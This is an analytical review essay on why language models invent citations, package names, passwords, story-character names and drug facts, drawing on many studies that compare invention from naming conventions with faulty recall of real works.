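Models invent more when there is less text about the real work, as the statistical theory's account of singletons suggests. Composition and faulty recall can both explain this. When a model has learned little about a work, it fills in more of the details from convention, and the details it did learn are easier to distort.

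### Why invented citations rarely come back

When someone repeats a request, real citations recur, but most invented ones don't. Xu and colleagues measured this with a stability score, which is one minus the ratio of distinct titles to total citations. DeepSeek scored highest in both categories, with 0.577 for valid citations and 0.226 for invented ones. This means that 100 of its valid citations contained about 42 distinct titles, while 100 of its invented ones contained about 77. The most frequent valid citations were famous papers such as "NeRF" in graphics and "U-Net" in computer vision.

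DeepSeek wrote far more valid citations than invented ones, so the valid ones had more chances to repeat. GPT-5 allows a fairer comparison because it wrote nearly equal numbers of each. Its valid citations scored 0.512 and its invented ones 0.040, a difference that unequal numbers can't explain.

Some of the valid titles that appear most often are obscure recent papers, such as "AttenTrack" in human-computer interaction, and the models may have copied these from the prompt's example of a representative paper. But each makes up only a few per cent of the valid citations in its field, too few to explain a gap this large.

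Naser found the same pattern. Of the citations that a model gave in only one of three attempts, 28.6 per cent matched a real work, compared with 88.9 per cent of those it gave in two or three. Similarly, 16.5 per cent of titles that only one model gave were real, compared with 87.4 per cent of titles that two models gave. If these figures include the prompts that supplied a list of real papers, they overstate the effect, because every model chose from the same list in response to those prompts.

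Invented package names repeat more consistently than invented citations. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated a question, the same invented package often appeared every time. The most likely reason for the difference is that a citation has more parts that can vary. Suppose a package name depends on one uncertain choice, and the most likely option has a probability of 80 per cent. Two attempts will both produce that option 64 per cent of the time. If a title depends on ten such independent choices, two attempts will both produce the most likely title only about 1.2 per cent of the time (0.64 to the power of 10). Citations could therefore repeat less often than package names even if the model assigns the same probability to its top option for each choice.

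The measurements also differ. Part of the package test probably ran at a temperature close to zero, where a model tends to give the same output on every run. The citation studies compared whole titles, so a title that changes by a few words counts as a new invention each time. Low repetition therefore doesn't rule out faulty recall of one paper. A better test would score surnames, venues and titles separately. If the model is assembling citations from parts, the venue should recur much more often than the full title.

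In Xu and colleagues' test, the more accurate models repeated their invented citations more. The four models with the lowest rates of invention had repetition scores between 0.175 and 0.226, while Microsoft's Phi-4, which invented 87 per cent of its citations, scored 0.007. A larger share of the more accurate models' errors may be distorted memories of particular papers. Mistakes by the checking software could also contribute, because real papers recur and the software would count any it failed to find as invented.

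### Composition or faulty recall

Naser gives the most direct argument for faulty recall. The audit's software compared each citation with its closest match in three databases, giving up to 60 points for shared title words, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. It confirmed citations as real if they scored at least 80. Of the rest, 58.3 per cent scored 65 to 79 and 31 per cent scored 50 to 64. Naser calls those scoring 50 to 64 near misses, meaning corrupted versions of real titles. Only 6.0 per cent scored below 30, and Naser concludes that models mostly distort real papers instead of inventing new ones.

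The scores are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. Most citations in the largest group are real, since a check of 75 confirmed 71. In the next group, a citation with the right author and year gets 40 points before the software compares titles. It needs only 10 more to count as a near miss, which it would get if its six-word title shared two words with a real paper's six-word title. If a model made up a title from a field's usual vocabulary and added a productive researcher's name, the citation would often score that high against some paper in a large database. As with package names, nobody has measured how close randomly recombined citations would come to real ones.

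Rao and Callison-Burch make a related argument from errors that occur together. When a model got the journal or conference wrong, it also failed to give the right DOI 98 per cent of the time. They take this as a sign that the model had used the record of a different paper. But their own count shows that this seldom happened, since only 14 of the 1,372 references with at least one error had three or more fields from another real source. Their calculation treats a missing field as an error, so incomplete references probably explain much of the overlap between the two errors.

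There is also some evidence that models simplify the parts they invent. In Naser's data, invented citations listed fewer authors than real ones, and only 5 per cent used "et al.", compared with 22 per cent of real ones. A program given only the citation text could use such differences to rank a random invented citation as more suspicious than a random real one 87.6 per cent of the time. Part of the difference may arise because some prompts included lists of real papers, which the models could copy. But the same difference would also appear if a model has learned what author lists generally look like and composes one when it has no particular list to reproduce.

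We think composition explains the overall form of most invented citations, while faulty recall supplies some of the pieces. Generic titles, dates that match the prompt and low repetition are all evidence for composition. The survey's identifier, the number 516 in *Zicherman* and the altered author list for MuSR are hard to explain unless the model had stored something about a particular work. A single citation can contain both composed and recalled parts, so one explanation may not cover all of it.

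Observation alone can't show how much each contributes, because outsiders usually can't check whether a particular paper was in the training data. As with package names, the training data may also have contained the error already. Ansari found the "Neuralrgb-d" citation in the first version of another paper, before it was corrected, and suggests that a model learned it there. The NeurIPS authors might instead have copied it themselves.

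Xu and colleagues traced a clearer case of an error that spread. One paper is titled "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty", but a version with the wrong ending, "under data shift", appeared in 16 of the papers they checked and has 220 citations on Google Scholar. The error probably comes from the citation button on the reviewing website OpenReview, which returns the wrong title. A model that learned this version and repeated it would seem to have altered the title itself.

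## What models produce when asked to invent a name or a random string

When a model names a package or paper that doesn't exist, it is hard to tell whether it was following a writing habit or failing to recall something real. Requests for a random number, a new password or a story character avoid this problem because there is no correct answer to recall, and the model has no reason to reply "I don't know". If its answers still follow a pattern, the pattern comes from how the model generates text.

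Names and numbers that a model invents on request are only partly comparable to packages it invents unasked, because the request changes the task. A model asked for a random number may write what people write when they want to seem random, whereas a model that invents a package writes what people write when they name a real one. The two tasks may use different processes inside the model. Requested inventions can still test the common inference that a model repeats an invented package because of faulty recall. If models also repeat themselves when there is no fact to recall, the repetition is weak evidence for that inference.

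### Random numbers

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test with 200 requests for a uniformly random choice in each format.

| Request | Most common answer | Observed share | Share in a uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 3.8% |
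| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 50% |

Entropy measures how much choice a distribution contains, in bits. If answer i has probability p(i), the entropy is

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i).

A uniform choice among 100 numbers has an entropy of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. If a model instead gives one number half the time and divides the other half evenly among the remaining 99, the entropy falls to 4.31 bits, the same as a uniform choice among about 20 numbers. In the test above, 42 made up 78 per cent of the answers, so the entropy was at most 2.2 bits, less than that of a uniform choice among five numbers.

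Telling a model not to give its most common answer doesn't make its answers varied. When the request added "Do not pick 42", the model answered 37 in 52 per cent of cases. Five other model families also concentrated on one number each, though not all on the same one.

Counts like these can't separate the model's own probabilities from the effects of the sampling settings. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed the probability of every possible answer instead of sampling. For each number, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of the tokens that spell it by the probability that the model then stops. Without that last step, the probability of "1" would include every answer that starts with 1, such as "17". The test covered 18 families of openly available models with at most 8 billion parameters.

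If a model chose uniformly from the numbers 1 to 30, each would have a probability of 3.3 per cent. The base version of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-7B came close, giving its most likely number, 19, a probability of 4.5 per cent. The post-trained version of Google's gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of 99.96 per cent. Discarding unlikely tokens before sampling, a common setting, hardly changed the distributions, so the concentration was already in the models' probabilities.

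Raising the temperature would help only a little in such an extreme case. Suppose a model writes each number as a single token, gives 17 a probability of 99.96 per cent and divides the rest evenly among the other 29 numbers. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 still leaves 17 with a probability of about 90 per cent. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) varied the temperature, the number range and the prompt language, and found that models often still gave nearly deterministic answers. The favorite numbers differed by model and language.

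Some models also avoid repetition when asked for a random sequence. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for ten random numbers from 0 to 10 in one reply. Every model's numbers were closer to uniformly distributed than when it gave a single number, but the post-trained models avoided repeating a number. Ten truly random draws from this range contain no repeats only about once in 650 tries. The base model repeated numbers about as often as random draws do.

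### Passwords

There are far more possible passwords than numbers from 1 to 100. The security company Irregular sent Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations, at a temperature of 0.7. According to Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation*, the model produced only 30 different passwords, and one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, appeared 18 times.

The other passwords look like recombinations of the same pieces, even though passwords wouldn't be expected to follow naming conventions. In Irregular's list, 26 of the 50 passwords begin with the eight characters `G7$kL9#m` and continue in nine different ways. The piece `Q2&xP4!` follows three different beginnings. The model may have seen the password it produced most often in training, but that wouldn't explain so many variants.

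No password in the list uses the same character twice. About three in four random 16-character passwords drawn from the 94 printable keyboard characters would repeat at least one. Irregular suggests that Claude avoids repeats because they look less random, an explanation that fits the number sequences.

Nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with "v", and most of Gemini 3 Flash's began with "K" or "k". All three models mixed capitals, lowercase letters, digits and symbols, as password rules usually require, but each favored different characters where the choice was arbitrary.

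VPN Central's *LLM-Generated Passwords Show Predictability, Repetition, and Low Entropy Flaws* cites an estimate of 27 bits of entropy for Claude's passwords, against 98 bits for a securely generated 16-character password. Even 27 bits is probably too high. One password accounted for 18 of the 50 in the sample. If its probability is 36 per cent, the others would need about 41 bits among themselves to bring the total to 27, and we would then hardly expect repeats among them. Yet three of the others also appeared twice. Entropy also understates the danger, since an attacker who tried the most common password first would have been right in 18 of the 50 cases.

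At a temperature of 1.0, the highest setting available for Claude, the same password appeared twice in ten attempts. A coding agent has a better remedy because it can run a real random generator. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually did so when Irregular asked it to "generate" a password, but it wrote one itself when asked to "suggest" one.

### Characters in stories

Readers of machine-written fiction have noticed that the same few names recur, and two studies from 2026 give counts. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts as short as "Write a story." Elias appeared in 26.5 per cent of the stories, Mara in 16.7 per cent and Elara in 13.1 per cent. More than half of the stories contained a lighthouse.

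The rates for each model look quite different, even though these averages suggest that the models share a set of favorite names. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

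Each of the three names appears mainly in one model's stories, and Claude rarely used any of them. The lighthouse is common in stories from all four models. The models are therefore more alike in the kind of story they write than in the name they give its hero.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, asked 20 models to write stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each including five pictured or listed objects in a fixed order. On average, between 21 and 23 per cent of a model's named characters had its most common name, whether or not the prompt told it to avoid clichéd names. Two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3 per cent of the time, as often as if the model chose evenly among about 14 names.

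Popularity among real people doesn't explain why these names appear so often. Except for Leo in French, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most common in the official register for the same language. Even so, 16.6 per cent of the characters in the French stories were named Leo, compared with 0.7 per cent of French newborns.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues also gave each model a list of its 20 most common names and told it not to use them. In English stories, the share of characters whose first name appears in the American register fell from 52.2 to 20.2 per cent, so the models turned to rarer or made-up names. They repeated these names too. Gemma used Hemlock 44 times, and Llama 3.3 70B, which seldom named its characters without the list, called 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine. This repetition is the closest parallel to an invented package name that keeps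 recurring, and it occurred in a task with no correct name to recall.

Some repeated names are also visibly built from shared parts. The stories contain Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane, as well as Luna Voss and Elias Thorne. Counting full names would treat these as five unrelated inventions, although they use only three first names and three surnames.

### Similar answers from different models

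For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended writing requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

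These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar human answers to the same request would be. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they acknowledge that this isn't a matched baseline. Such pairs mostly answer different requests, and any two descriptions of a slim phone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem.

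Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make this objection in detail in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They argue that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, although some remains after they allow for this. They also dispute the best-known example, in which metaphors about time from all 25 models appeared to form two groups, rivers and weavers. Their own clustering and labelling contradicted this. They leave open whether the hivemind effect is real.

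Names and passwords provide firmer evidence of agreement between models than similarity scores do, because two strings either match or don't. Judged by exact matches, models seem to agree less than the term "hivemind" suggests. The same was true of invented packages, most of which came from only one model.

### How much of the text is new

A model could repeat names because it copies them from its training data. In 2021, McCoy and colleagues introduced RAVEN, a set of measures for checking whether pieces of generated text occur in the training data, and applied it to GPT-2 and three smaller models. Links between individual words in the models' text were less novel than in human writing, but whole sentence structures were at least as novel. GPT-2 also sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words.

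RAVEN also covered newly formed words. GPT-2's new words usually followed the rules of English word formation, but its new text fairly often had problems of meaning, such as self-contradiction. McCoy and colleagues found evidence that GPT-2 both combined learned parts and worked by analogy with particular examples. Analogy falls somewhere between composition and faulty recall, since the model starts from one stored item but changes it in a regular way.

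In 2024, Merrill and colleagues searched the full training data of the Pythia models for word sequences of any length from text the models generated. Compared with human writing, the generated text had a smaller share of novel sequences among those longer than four items and a larger share among shorter ones. Larger models and more restrictive sampling reduced novelty. The result for short sequences seems to conflict with RAVEN's, but the two studies used different models, training data and human texts.

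Hamilton and Mimno applied this kind of search to three names that OLMo 3 often uses in stories. The model's training data is public, so they could count how often each name occurs there. In the fiction from the pretraining data, Mara was the most common (8.7 per million words), followed by Elias (4.0) and Elara (1.2). In the stories from the post-training data, the order was reversed, with Elara at 108, Elias at 52.7 and Mara at 21.7. The model's own stories had the same order as the post-training data, but with much larger gaps. Elara was five times as common as Mara in the post-training stories and 78 times as common in the model's output.

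The matching order suggests that post-training supplied the favorites and then exaggerated them, though with only three names it could be a coincidence. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words that Hamilton and Mimno identified as typical of generated stories, so models can't just be repeating those words as often as the stories do. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, which are common in the other stories. Nobody retrained the model without the suspected source documents to see whether Elara would disappear, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues overstate this work when they describe it as tracing the pattern to those documents.

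New names that resemble no real ones seem to take extra effort. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, needed fictitious people, places and organisations for a reasoning test, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to propose them. Their prompt forbids ordinary names, slight edits of famous ones, stock words such as "Nova" and "Prime", and town-like endings such as "-ton" and "-bridge" when the result looks like a real name. Its examples of bad answers include Stembridge and Redwick. The researchers also searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure that the names didn't exist. The prompt doesn't show how often the model would produce such names without these rules, and some of the rules may be precautions. But they cover the easy ways to make up a name, which are to reuse one, alter one or join familiar parts.

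### What post-training narrows

Random numbers show most clearly what each stage of training contributes, because Ansari could compare base and post-trained versions of the same model. In all 15 model families where both versions gave usable answers, the post-trained version's distribution over the numbers 1 to 30 was less uniform. Making the distribution uniform would require moving 6 to 50 per cent of the probability in the base models and 26 to 97 per cent in the post-trained ones.

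Models already have some of these habits after pretraining. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, base models were most likely to answer 7 in 11 of 16 tests, and post-trained models in 28 of 33. People also favor 7. In data Ansari cites, 28.4 per cent of 1,770 respondents chose it when asked for a number from 0 to 9. Base models also gave the lowest and highest numbers in a range only 30 to 60 per cent as often as the numbers between them. Post-trained models almost never gave either.

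One explanation for the narrowing is that the people who rate answers during post-training prefer familiar text. Mozo Quesada and colleagues attribute this explanation to Zhang and colleagues. Training on such ratings would act like a lower temperature, making likely answers even more likely. This can't be the whole explanation, since post-training sometimes changed which answer was most likely. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 a probability of 17.8 per cent, more than any other number, while the post-trained version gave 15 a probability of 99.3 per cent. Post-training also changed how often models gave multiples of 10. Base models gave them about as often as a uniform choice would, but post-trained models rarely did.

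Some of the difference between the base and post-trained models may come from how they were prompted. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Ansari showed them two sample questions with answers before asking for a number, but asked the post-trained models directly. The evidence for names is weaker still, because Hamilton and Mimno collected stories only from post-trained models.

Post-training doesn't seem to erase the variety, because models can produce many more names than they use when they write the first one that comes up. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write stories with placeholders for the names, then propose five sets of names with a probability for each, and picked one set at random according to those probabilities. The chance that two characters had the same name fell from 7.3 to 0.8 per cent. Placeholders alone also made shared names less common, so asking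 for several options probably explains only part of the gain. Surnames may explain another part, because models added them much more often under this method and the main count treats Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. Elara remained the most common name in one Qwen model's stories, at 9 to 12 per cent of characters.

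## Experiments with made-up names and controlled training data

Researchers who collect invented packages and citations often can't tell whether a name that looks invented actually exists, or whether the model saw the correct name in training. Experimenters can avoid the first problem by making up a name, checking that nobody uses it, and asking a model about it. They can avoid the second by controlling the training data, as Miao and Kearns did with film records, so that they know which facts the model has seen.

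In these experiments, the researcher supplies a made-up name and the model invents what it refers to. This reverses the usual task, as when ChatGPT started from a programmer's need and invented the name arangodb. Both tasks depend on a learned link between a name's form and the kind of thing it names. But a model might use that link better in one direction than the other, just as people can recognise drug endings they would never think of themselves.

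### Drugs that exist only as names

Drug names suit this kind of experiment because the World Health Organization standardises many of the affixes in generic names. For example, "-cillin" marks a penicillin antibiotic. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from the American Medical Association's list of 655 affixes, which gives a definition and an example drug for each. They dropped two irregular examples and made three versions of each of the other 653 names: the real drug (such as ampicillin), a fake drug with the real ending but a nonce, or meaningless, stem (dimicillin), and a wholly nonce word (dimiglimto). They searched Google for every fake drug and found none in use as a medication.

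Ten models answered two kinds of question about these names. The multiple-choice question asked what the drug was and offered four answers: the definition that fits the name's ending, two definitions of unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". The open question asked whether the drug was effective and appropriate for a condition that the real drug treats. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each open answer treated the drug as real. Its judgements matched human labels in 92.3 per cent of 300 cases.

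Models gave the matching definition more often for fake drugs than for nonce words, and they more often discussed the fake drugs as real medications. In the multiple-choice test, larger models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Google's Gemini models, relied on the ending more than smaller ones did. The effect also appeared when the question was only "What is dimicillin?", with no mention of an illness, and when the stem was an everyday word, as in "tablecillin".

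The size of the effect is harder to judge. Mo and colleagues' results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small model, work out to about 43 per cent correct definitions for real drugs and 23 per cent matching definitions for fake ones. Random guessing among four answers would give 25 per cent, so the second figure means little without the comparison with nonce words. Mo and colleagues also contradict themselves about how many endings work reliably with different stems, describing them as few in the main text and widespread in an appendix.

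Two models with extra medical training, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT, did worst on the open questions. They often treated real drugs, fake drugs and nonce words alike as valid medications. Telling models to reason before answering made them more cautious about fake drugs, but also slightly more likely to reject real ones.

### Separating the ending from the rest of the name

A model could answer correctly about ampicillin because it knows the drug or from the ending alone. To distinguish these, Mo and colleagues also combined real stems with made-up endings, which gives four versions of every name. The probabilities in this table are invented and represent how strongly a model prefers the right definition for two imaginary drugs.

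| Version of the name | Pattern | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stem, real ending | ampicillin | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Nonce stem, real ending | dimicillin | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Real stem, nonce ending | ampiglimto | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Nonce stem, nonce ending | dimiglimto | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The affix score is the share of the model's total response to the real name that the ending produces by itself:

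affix score = (p(real ending only) − p(neither)) / (p(both) − p(neither)).

For drug A this is (0.70 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 0.75. The stem score uses the same formula with the real stem only, and comes to 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. The holistic score measures what appears only when the right stem and the right ending occur together:

holistic score = (p(both) − p(real ending only) − p(real stem only) + p(neither)) / (p(both) − p(neither)).

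For drug A this is also 0.125, and the three scores always add up to 1. Drug B has the same probability for the real name, but its affix score is only 0.06 and its holistic score is 0.81. The model's prediction depends mostly on the whole name for drug B, but mostly on the ending for drug A.

Mo and colleagues averaged each score over ten sets of nonce parts and put a drug in the category with the highest score if that score led by at least 0.1. If the real name didn't reliably raise the probability by more than 0.1 over the nonce version, they recorded "no signal". They did this for OLMo, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meditron3-7B, a medical version of Qwen.

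| Model and task | Affix | Holistic | Stem or mixed | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 34 | 384 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 40 | 250 |
| Meditron, multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 55 | 242 |
| OLMo, open questions | 80 | 172 | 67 | 334 |
| Qwen, open questions | 110 | 187 | 98 | 258 |
| Meditron, open questions | 39 | 97 | 43 | 474 |

Mo and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like knowledge of drugs is extrapolation from the form of their names. This fits the multiple-choice results best, in which the ending dominated for 45 to 51 per cent of the drugs with a signal. But the task there is to identify the drug's class, which the ending is meant to convey, and a pharmacist would use it too. On the open questions, the ending dominated for only 22 to 28 per cent. In all six rows the largest group is the drugs with no signal, so the models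 often responded to a real drug much as they did to a meaningless string.

A high affix score shows that the name's ending is enough to produce the answer, but it doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge of the real drug. If a model gives the antibiotic definition a probability of 0.90 for both ampicillin and dimicillin, the affix score is 1, even if the model was trained on thousands of articles about ampicillin.

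Mo and colleagues also counted how often each drug appears in OLMo's public training text. Holistic scores were higher for common drugs, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.19 in the two tasks. Affix scores were lower for common drugs in the multiple-choice task, with a correlation of −0.21. These correlations are weak, but they are in the direction we would expect if a model relies more on convention when its training data contains less about a particular item. The citation studies found more inventions for obscure papers, which fits the same explanation.

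The models seldom mentioned the ending when asked to justify a choice. Mo and colleagues asked each of the three models to explain its answers about the fake versions of 70 drugs from the affix category. Meditron chose the definition that fits the ending in 42 cases and mentioned the ending in 2 of them. Qwen mentioned it in 8 of 41 cases and OLMo in 12 of 26. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of where an invented name or fact came from.

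### Mixed answers

When a model accepts the fake drug dimicillin as real, it usually makes other claims about it besides calling it an antibiotic. Mo and colleagues took 70 answers that treated a fake drug as real, and two annotators, one with a medical background, tried to trace every claim in them to a real drug. All the claims were traceable in 22 answers, none were in 15, and the other 33 mixed traceable claims with fabricated ones. Models often presented the fake drug as another name for a real one and gave it that drug's properties.

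The mixed answers are good evidence that composition and faulty recall can occur together. The drug didn't exist, so the model couldn't have learned facts about it and distorted them. It seems to have used the name's ending to identify a drug class, taken some details from real members of that class, and made up the rest. The *Zicherman* citation similarly contained a memorized number in an otherwise conventional but false reference.

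The model may not have recalled a real drug, though, even when a claim can be traced to one. If a model says that dimicillin kills bacteria, the claim can be traced to ampicillin, but it is also true of penicillins in general and can be inferred from the ending "-cillin". Only details specific to one drug suggest faulty recall, and the percentages don't separate these from general claims.

The same problem affects models' errors about real drugs. Antazoline is an antihistamine, but OLMo described it as a drug that constricts blood vessels. Mo and colleagues attribute this to confusion with naphazoline. However, most well-known drugs that end in "-azoline" constrict blood vessels, so a model could make this mistake from the ending without recalling any one of them. OLMo's answer about seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, cited a trial called "MONALISA" in which the drug, combined with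 letrozole, helped women with advanced breast cancer. The real MONALEESA trials tested a related drug, ribociclib, and one of them combined it with letrozole in such patients. No convention would lead a model to that combination of details, so faulty recall is a much better explanation here.

Most open answers that accepted a fake drug expressed no uncertainty. The share that did was 33.6 per cent for Meditron, 27.1 per cent for OLMo and 1.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

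### Where in the network the ending acts

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. To find out where the ending has its effect, Mo and colleagues used activation patching on Qwen and on OLMo, which has 32 layers. They ran a model on a question about a fake drug, such as dimicillin, and saved these numbers. Then they ran it on the same question about a fully made-up word, such as dimiglimto, and replaced the numbers for one token in one layer with the saved ones. If this raised the probability of the antibiotic definition, the saved numbers must have carried information from the ending. They tested 168 sets of names covering 56 affixes, and used only names that split into the same number of tokens.

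The overwriting had strong effects at the last token of the drug's name, in the early-middle layers (roughly 2 to 10), and at the last token of the prompt, in later layers, just before the model writes its answer. Mo and colleagues infer that the model works out the drug's class from the ending while it processes the name, then passes this information to the point where it answers. Transferring the stem's information in the same way had little effect.

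For drugs in the affix category, transferring numbers from the real name had about the same effect as transferring them from the fake one. For drugs in the holistic category, the real name had a larger effect. Composition roughly predicts the affix result, since the same information drives the answer whether or not the drug exists. However, Mo and colleagues had sorted the drugs by how the model answered about the real and fake names, so some of the agreement follows from the sorting.

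Adding or subtracting a single pattern of numbers also changed OLMo's answers. The researchers trained this pattern on pairs of fake drugs with the same ending, where the model had accepted one and called the other non-existent. Subtracting the pattern in layer 8 switched the answer to "non-existent drug" in 84 per cent of the cases where the model had strongly preferred the definition. Adding it produced the opposite switch in 76 per cent of the cases where the model had strongly preferred "non-existent drug". A random pattern had almost no effect.

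Mo and colleagues describe this pattern as controlling how much the model relies on the ending. But both names in every training pair had the same ending and differed in whether the model accepted them, so the pattern may control acceptance more than reliance on the ending. If so, it is more relevant to failure to abstain than to composition.

### Packages that were never published

Package names allow a similar test. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some asked for a mathematical impossibility, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others asked the model to use a package, programming feature or standard that doesn't exist, or misspelled a real package's name. The researchers also wrote 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled, and tested 17 openly available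 models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Another model judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 94 per cent of a sample of 138.

Seventeen models received a request for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a nonexistent npm package described as a tool for loading settings from a file. Sixteen of them fabricated an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, replied with an install command, sample code, a list of options and a security tip. In its answer about another nonexistent package, @secure-io/sanitize, MiniMax-M3 attributed the package to Microsoft.

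Across all models, 94 per cent of requests for nonexistent npm packages led to fabricated answers, compared with 14 per cent of requests that misspelled a real package name. Rates varied for other kinds of software, but their order was the same in the five largest models (80 billion parameters or more) as in the full set.

| Nonexistent item | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm package (JavaScript) | 94% | 87% |
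| crates.io package (Rust) | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| PyPI package (Python) | 63% | 50% |
| Java library feature | 33% | 15% |

Dasu and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that look suspicious and comply with those that look ordinary, even when the task is impossible. A well-formed name seems to trigger compliance because nothing about it obviously suggests that the package doesn't exist. Assuming that the package exists is usually reasonable, since most people who ask how to use a package have a real one in mind. The training text must also contain many questions about packages followed by explanations, and very few followed by a statement that the package doesn't exist.

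The contrast with misspelled names is weaker evidence than it appears from the two percentages, because the judge counted an answer as correct if it silently replaced the misspelled name with the real one. A model can do this without detecting the mistake, since the real name is by far the most probable thing to write. The name dotenv-vault-lite has no such correction. A package called dotenv-vault exists, but "-lite" is a common ending for a smaller version of a program, so the longer name looks like a separate package rather than a typo.

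The benchmark also has no requests for packages with meaningless names, which would test plausibility more directly. The nonce words in the drug experiment served that purpose, and models accepted them less often than the fake drugs. The npm figure comes from only twelve requests, or 204 answers. Since Dasu and colleagues wrote each set of names by hand, the differences between programming languages may partly reflect how convincing those names were.

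Larger models were much better at recognising mathematical impossibilities, where the fabrication rate fell from 84 per cent for models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32 per cent for the five largest. For nonexistent packages, features and standards, it fell only from 88 to 61 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated an answer to all 22 requests for npm and Rust packages. The exception was MiniMax-M3, which writes long chains of reasoning before it answers and fabricated answers to half of those requests. But it sometimes reached its output limit without answering, even on tasks that had a solution.

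A model can learn about a well-known impossibility from its training text, but no one writes that a made-up package such as dotenv-vault-lite was never published. The model can only infer this from the name's absence in that text. A larger model may have been trained on more real names, but it still needs some way to detect that a name is missing.

The rate of fabrication also varied with the wording of the request. It was 64 per cent when the request was for internal documentation, 44 per cent when the request began "Quick question" and 43 per cent when the user claimed to be learning the language. Each request appeared with only one of these framings, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves. In 19 per cent of all fabricated answers, the model warned that the item might not exist or that the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. The models refused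 only one of the 1,547 requests they could have fulfilled.

### Rules and analogies

A model that composes names by following a convention might have learned a general rule, such as "the package has the same name as the product", or it might form each new name by analogy with the most similar names it has stored. For ArangoDB, both could produce arangodb, the second by analogy with mongodb.

In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (2025), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues looked for cases where rules and analogies give different answers. They used English nouns formed by adding "-ity" or "-ness" to an adjective. Adjectives that end in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" (availability) and those in "-ish" take "-ness" (selfishness), while those in "-ive" and "-ous" vary. The researchers made up 50 adjectives for each of these four endings, checked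 that none occurred in the training text of GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and compared the probabilities GPT-J gave to the two possible nouns for each adjective.

In their 2024 preprint, Hofmann and colleagues then fitted two simpler programs to the same training text. The rule program extracts rules and applies the most reliable one that fits. The analogy program stores examples and picks the ending whose examples are most similar overall to the new word. The two programs made identical predictions for the regular endings. For the variable ones, the best version of the analogy program agreed with GPT-J on 68.8 per cent of "-ive" words and 70.3 per cent of "-ous" words, compared with 66.2 and 65.7 per cent for the best version of the rule program. The difference was statistically significant only for "-ous".

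The rule and analogy programs can disagree, as they did on the made-up word "pepulative". The rule program chose "-ity" because it is the more reliable ending after "-tive". One of the closest real words is "manipulative", and the training text contained "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times. The analogy program that counted every occurrence therefore chose "-ness", and so did GPT-J. A version of the analogy program that counted each distinct word once chose "-ity".

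Hofmann and colleagues found further evidence in real words. GPT-J was more confident about nouns that it had seen often, even for the most regular endings. A model that applied a rule to all regular words should be equally confident about common and rare ones, so this result rules out a model that never stores regular words. GPT-J could still use a mixture of rules and memories, because memories of common words would also raise its confidence.

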